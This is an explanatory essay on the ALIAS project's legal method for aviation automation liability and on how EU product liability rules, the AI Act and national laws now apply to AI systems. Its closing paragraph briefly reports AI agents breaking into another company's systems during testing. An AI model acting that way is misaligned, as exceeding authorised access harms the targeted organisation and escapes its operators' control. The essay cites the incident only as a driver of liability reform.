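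In *Design according to liabilities*, a paper presented in Bologna in December 2015, the ALIAS team compared four levels of automation for handling an aircraft visible only by ADS-B. The level of automation affects who makes the decision. If the system only displays the other aircraft, the crew must judge whether there is a danger. If it issues an instruction to climb, they are supposed to obey, and a crew that follows a false advisory has a good defence against a charge of negligence. More of the liability would then probably fall on the manufacturer or on whoever was responsible for the wrong position.

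But a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by withholding the advisory. After a collision, a victim could cite the Spanish TCAS ruling to argue that the system was defective because it received the other aircraft's position and issued no warning. The manufacturer would have a stronger defence if a mandatory standard had required the system to ignore unconfirmed ADS-B positions, so it has an interest in the standard specifying how to treat them.

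EUROCAE, the European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, had assigned the writing of that standard to its Working Group 75. Hanna Schebesta, a lawyer on the ALIAS team, attended the group's meeting near Heathrow in February 2015, where the members discussed the draft performance standards for ACAS X and the treatment of aircraft visible only by ADS-B. She had about ten minutes to present the Legal Case. After the trial, the group invited the team back to present the results.

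In September 2014, Contissa told drone operators at a course in Naples that the existing liability rules were not ready for remotely piloted aircraft in civil airspace. The trial on these aircraft addressed that problem. In May 2016, the team presented the trial at a workshop on European drone regulation in Pisa as a possible way to analyse drone operators' liability and find measures to reduce it.

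Both user groups commented on the results at the third ALIAS conference, in Florence in October 2015. The team then used engineers' comments to revise the first step of the method, lawyers' and judges' comments to revise the legal analysis maps, and insurers' comments to revise the third step. It also wrote guidelines for including the Legal Case in SESAR's Business Case, its assessment of whether an investment is worthwhile.

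The team reported that the process was generally easy to use and follow, and that the experts found the legal design measures relevant and useful. They considered the revised method ready for industry use. However, the same report said that the method required "continuous guidance of experts for the entire process" and relied heavily on the project's own members to apply it, collect the data and present the results.

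The second statement considerably weakens the first. The trials showed that aviation experts could follow the process and see some value in it when its inventors did most of the work. The team did not compare the results with what an ordinary legal review would have found, so it is hard to say how much the maps contributed.

### Two objections from collision avoidance experts

Ken Carpenter chaired Working Group 75 and belonged to the ACAS X user group. Garfield Dean of EUROCONTROL was the working group's secretary and the team's main contact for the trial. Both knew the technology and the method well. In conference slides, they objected that the Legal Case ignores the probability of an accident and that legal measures move risk between actors without improving safety.

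The objection about probability is hard to answer because Contissa and colleagues define legal risk as the probability and severity of an unwanted legal outcome. Their legal risk maps show which liabilities could follow from a failure but contain no estimate of how often it would occur, so two failures can look identical even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other.

This also makes the legal measures hard to price. Suppose a software failure would cost the producer €10 million under the contract clause described above. The clause costs the producer €100,000 a year on average if it expects one such failure in 100 years of operation, but only €1,000 a year if it expects one in 10,000 years. Neither side can tell whether the clause is worth having without knowing roughly how often such failures will happen.

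A Safety Case could supply some of the missing estimates, but the Legal Case does not require one. The team recognised the gap in 2013 and planned to look at combining their maps with fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of smaller failures. The improvements they listed in 2016 did not include combining the two.

The objection about safety applies to some measures more than others. A clearer display or a better manual can prevent accidents as well as claims. A contract that only reallocates the loss can still improve safety if it puts the loss on a party able to reduce the risk, which is the incentive argument that Simoncini and Contissa had made. Insurance may weaken that incentive.

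Dean and Carpenter seem mostly right about the software clause, the team's own example. The clause makes a producer pay for defects that the best available knowledge could not have revealed, but it gives the producer no immediate way to find them. The producer may invest in better testing methods or just raise its price. The clause could have some effect in borderline cases, where a producer might otherwise skimp on testing and hope to convince a court that the defects could not have been found.

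The team's main argument for the method is that managers who ignore legal questions to save time during development will face them again at deployment, when they have fewer options. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear that legal analysis slows innovation, though the team gave no figures for the savings. The argument doesn't address the missing probabilities, but it partly answers the safety objection, because an early analysis can lead engineers to change the design.

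### Reluctance and uptake

In 2013 Contissa and colleagues wrote that suppliers, air navigation service providers and authorities all agreed that liability needed to be addressed early. By 2016 the team had found that the focus on liability often made organisations reluctant to take part. Some feared that the analysis would uncover legal risks and slow their projects down.

That fear has some basis. A completed Legal Case lists the ways a product might fail and the people who might be liable, so it would be useful to a victim's lawyer after an accident. The makers of TCAS lost their state-of-the-art defence because engineers had already proposed a correction. A manufacturer is better off recording a weakness if it then fixes it, but if it decides the fix is too expensive, the record becomes evidence against it. The team responded by explaining more clearly that the method is meant to help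 innovation, which does not address this problem.

Pilots were more welcoming, and the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, called the project's 2014 conference "a successful first attempt" to deal with liability for new systems before the first major accident.

When ALIAS II ended in mid-2016, the team was developing a software tool to take users through every step, from describing the technology to producing the final report. The tool was their main way of addressing the method's dependence on experts. They were also considering patenting the method and the tool, and had contacted an editor about a book. EUROCONTROL's training portal hosted a three-lesson online course, which the team committed to maintaining for at least a year.

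The team ran both trials itself, so neither tested whether an outside group could use the method on its own. Such a group would also have lacked many of the project's internal documents, which were still unpublished.

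## How far the aviation work anticipated the debate on AI liability

After ALIAS, Contissa also wrote about machines outside aviation. In his 2017 article on the Überlingen litigation, he called for new ways of dividing decisions between people and machines in socio-technical systems generally. That same year, he and two colleagues at Bologna worked out one such division for self-driving cars.

### A dial for self-driving cars

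Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider a car that can stay on course or swerve but will kill someone either way. In one version, it must choose between killing several pedestrians and killing one passer-by. In the others, swerving kills its passenger and staying on course kills one or more pedestrians.

A human driver who did not cause the danger could probably escape punishment for staying on course in every case. The law condemns deliberate killing more than a failure to prevent deaths, which protects him when only strangers are at risk, and he can plead necessity when his own life is at risk. A programmer who made the same choices months earlier would have a weaker defence. He decided in advance who would die, so he can hardly claim that he let events take their course. His own life was never in danger, so many courts might refuse the plea of necessity. Contissa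 and colleagues think no legal system would let him program a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

"The Ethical Knob" proposes a dial that the passenger in a self-driving car sets in advance, somewhere between altruism and egoism. The passenger could then plead necessity much as a driver can, though she might still owe compensation and would probably pay more for insurance. The manufacturer would in principle have no more liability than the maker of an ordinary car.

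The dial gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1 and the other person's life the remainder. Because real accidents involve probabilities, the car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose the passenger chooses 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the car stays on course. With equal weights it would have swerved (0.25 against 0.35), so her preference has raised the chance of a death from 50% to 70%. At a setting of 0.99, a 2% risk to the passenger outweighs the certain death of a pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt that necessity would still excuse her at that setting, and they would also hold the manufacturer liable if the dial allowed an illegal choice.

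The dial is a legal design measure of the kind ALIAS had looked for. Dean and Carpenter's objection to the Legal Case also applies to the dial, since it moves liability to the passenger without making anybody safer, and the selfish settings make other people less safe. The dial also covers very little. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian never reaches the choice between two lives, and the dial does not settle who is liable for that failure.

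### The new product rules and their start date

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will change European law on such failures. It will replace the 1985 product liability directive for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day outside both directives, but a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The 1985 directive will still govern older products, and since victims generally have ten years to sue, courts could be applying it well into the 2030s.

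A directive needs national legislation to take effect, and much of that legislation is late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Where a state misses the deadline, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they generally cannot apply the directive itself against a private company.

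### One collision under two sets of rules

Suppose a software company supplies an air navigation service provider with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The company trained the tool on recorded traffic, and every three months it retrains the tool and installs the new version. After one retraining, the tool underestimates how fast a new type of aircraft climbs. It predicts that two aircraft will pass safely, the controller accepts this advice, and the aircraft collide. Two hundred people die, and their families' losses are €500,000 per death, or €100 million in total.

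| Question | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool a product? | Probably, if it runs on the provider's own computers; doubtful if it is an online service | Yes, however the company supplies it |
| Is it an excuse that the flaw arose after the launch? | Possibly | No, if it came from software or updates within the company's control |
| Is it an excuse that nobody could have discovered the flaw? | Yes, judged by knowledge at the launch, unless national law removes the defence | Yes, judged by knowledge throughout the period of control, with the same exception |
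| Who must prove the defect? | The families | The families, with rights to evidence and some presumptions in their favour |
| Does the controller's negligence reduce the claim against the company? | No | No |
| Can a state cap the company's total liability for deaths? | Yes, at €70 million or more | No |

Under the Legal Case, the analyst first had to ask whether software was a product or a service, and the new rules settle that question. The preamble to the adopted text, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software in the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

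It also excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. This is a problem for Contissa's closest precedent, the American chart cases. A badly designed radar display is software and therefore a product, but a company that supplies only the data for an electronic chart could argue that the data is information. The families might reply that a continuous data feed can count as a component of the product that depends on it. The preamble gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example.

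The retraining matters most under the old rules. The company could argue that the flaw did not exist when it first supplied the tool. The families could reply that each retrained version is a new product, a point on which Emanuilov found the law unclear in 2017. The new directive largely removes this argument from 9 December 2026, because it treats a manufacturer that can still update its software as still in control of it. If the tool instead kept learning by itself in the control room, a substantial change in its behaviour would make it a new product on the date of the change, so a tool sold in November 2026 could later come under the new directive.

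The preamble's reason for this is that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is similar to Contissa's comparison of an autonomous system with an employee, but he treated the organisation using the system as the employer, while the European legislators made the manufacturer liable.

The ALIAS maps had set out legal arguments but gave little help with proof to a victim who cannot see how the machine works. Under the new Article 9, the families must first make their claim plausible, and the court can then order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. If it complies but the model is too complex for the families to prove their case, the court presumes a defect once they show that one was likely, and they do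 not have to explain how the model works. The company may rebut either presumption.

These powers give organisations a further reason to be wary of a Legal Case, since a court could now order a manufacturer to disclose one. Reed Smith warns that the law in many EU countries does not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers from disclosure. Keeping no records is a poor solution, though, because courts can also require a defendant to compile evidence, and a manufacturer without records will find it hard to rebut a presumption.

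If the court puts 20% of the blame on the controller, the families can still recover the full €100 million from the company, which must then try to get €20 million back from the provider under national law. In the Spanish ruling on the Überlingen case, by contrast, ACSS paid only half because Arizona law reduced its share. European law was already stricter than that in 1985, but a state that had adopted the lowest permitted cap would have left €30 million of this loss outside the product claim.

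Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the airlines could not claim for their aircraft, and the airport in the team's hypothetical drone accident could not claim for its building. These losses remain a matter of contract, insurance and national law, where most of the Legal Case's measures operate. An airline that has compensated passengers may be able to take over their claims against the manufacturer.

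Other provisions match problems the team had met in collision avoidance. A court must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which is very close to the Spanish ruling on TCAS. It must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. That includes the effect of wrong ADS-B positions from other aircraft, which was the worry in the ACAS X trial. A manufacturer could hardly call such errors unforeseeable now that ICAO has documented them.

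Producers keep the regulatory compliance defence, but only where the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so the gap that Schebesta described remains. They also keep the state-of-the-art defence, except in states such as Finland that exclude it. Emanuilov had feared that this defence would become useless to producers of learning systems. The new wording does little to resolve that concern, since producers must now keep up with new research for as long as they control the product.

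### The provider and the controller

The directive covers manufacturers and sellers, so the families' claim against a provider that merely buys the tool depends on national law. If the controller was negligent, the provider, as her employer, will usually have to pay. If she was not, and the provider had good reason to buy the tool, a claim based on fault fails. Under Contissa's comparison with an employer, the provider would be liable in that case too, because it would be responsible for the machine's mistakes as well as the controller's. The EU has not adopted such a rule.

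Some providers could still become manufacturers without intending to. The directive covers organisations that develop a product for their own use, even if they are publicly funded. It also covers those that substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service. A provider that retrained the tool on its own radar recordings might meet that description, so the contract should specify beforehand who may retrain it.

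The European Commission had proposed separate rules for claims based on fault. Its AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It would have helped the families against a provider only if that provider had been careless. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

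Italy has gone ahead alone with a decree under which, since 30 September 2026, its courts have presumed a causal link between a breach and the damage in civil cases about AI (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). An earlier draft let victims claim directly from the insurer but did not make insurance compulsory (NT+ Diritto, *Danni da intelligenza artificiale*, 2026), so that right would have been of little use against an uninsured defendant.

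The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets rules on the human supervision of AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand a system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act affects air traffic management only indirectly, because the Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes aviation safety rules for AI. An amending package has since delayed a core part of the Act.

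None of this settles what a controller is liable for. Like the 2012 ALIAS paper, the AI Act has no test for how much trust in a machine is reasonable, but it does list the conditions a supervisor needs to do the job. If the display did not show that the tool's advice was uncertain for the new aircraft type, or if the controller had been trained to accept that advice, her lawyer would have a good defence against a claim of negligence. Blame would then shift towards the people who designed the display or the training, as Contissa had expected in 2011.

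### Aviation's own rules on AI

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance in March 2024 on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. It covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, not systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's job is to approve products as safe, and neither document settles who compensates victims.

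The ALIAS team left open whether their hypothetical aircraft was still remotely piloted after it lost its command link. Drone rules have since settled this. The EU's 2019 drone regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, but EASA's guidance excludes flights where the pilot cannot intervene because the link has failed. The aircraft would therefore have remained remotely piloted in law, though this does not determine who pays for the damage to the building.

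Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues studied the certification of advanced automation in SESAR-funded research. Certification matters for liability even where certifiers never mention liability. Under the new directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption of defect if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Compliance helps the manufacturer much less than a breach helps the claimant. One approach Emanuilov reviewed was a licence for autonomous systems, modelled on a pilot's, which a system would earn by demonstrating knowledge and skill. He argues that a manufacturer could not use such a licence as a defence, because no rule would have required the behaviour that caused the accident.

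### Resemblance and influence

The project's lawyers asked several of the questions that European legislators later answered, but this does not show that the legislators took them from ALIAS. One line of influence within aviation law is documented. Schebesta took the Legal Case to the ACAS X standards group and then wrote about the liability of standard-setters. Emanuilov relied repeatedly on her article in a 2017 SESAR conference paper and endorsed her call to consider manufacturers' liability when drafting standards. He cited Contissa and colleagues only once, on the complexity of socio-technical systems.

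Emanuilov's paper also recommended that the EU list software as a product and include software as a service, and the 2024 directive does both. But the Commission took the view as early as 1988 that the old directive covered software, and it later acknowledged that no court had confirmed this. It was therefore already considering the question independently of aviation lawyers. The new directive's preamble gives new technologies, difficulties of proof and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice as reasons for the reform, and its example of a safety device is a smoke alarm, not an aviation system. The preamble does not mention ALIAS, which proves little because preambles seldom credit scholars, but no link between the project and the directive has yet been shown.

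*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an October 2026 report for the European Commission (DG CNECT), bears a more distant resemblance to the aviation work. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to explain how companies that make general-purpose AI models should assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Legal Case also began with a table of who was responsible for what, but it covered several organisations and aimed to settle who would pay, whereas the report deals with preventing harm within a single company's structure.

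### Systems the project did not plan for

The Legal Case relies on a design staying unchanged long enough to be analysed. In the example above, the analyst would have to repeat the analysis every three months, and the failure might be one that no engineer had thought to list. Contissa's comparison with an employer works better here because it does not depend on anyone foreseeing the mistake.

General-purpose models create a different difficulty. ALIAS expected a producer to build a system for a known task, such as detecting conflicts or avoiding collisions. A supplier today might build its tool on a model that another company trained for no particular task. Under the new directive, the model's maker could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, but not if the defect came from the supplier's design or instructions. The maker would probably argue that a model can be sound and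 still unsuitable for separating aircraft. The supplier is liable to the victims either way, and it bears the whole loss if the model was free, open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses this division of responsibility between companies with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours new liability rules.

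The project also assumed that a system causes harm after it has been put into service. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which added to calls for liability rules. The new directive is poorly suited to accidents during testing, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.
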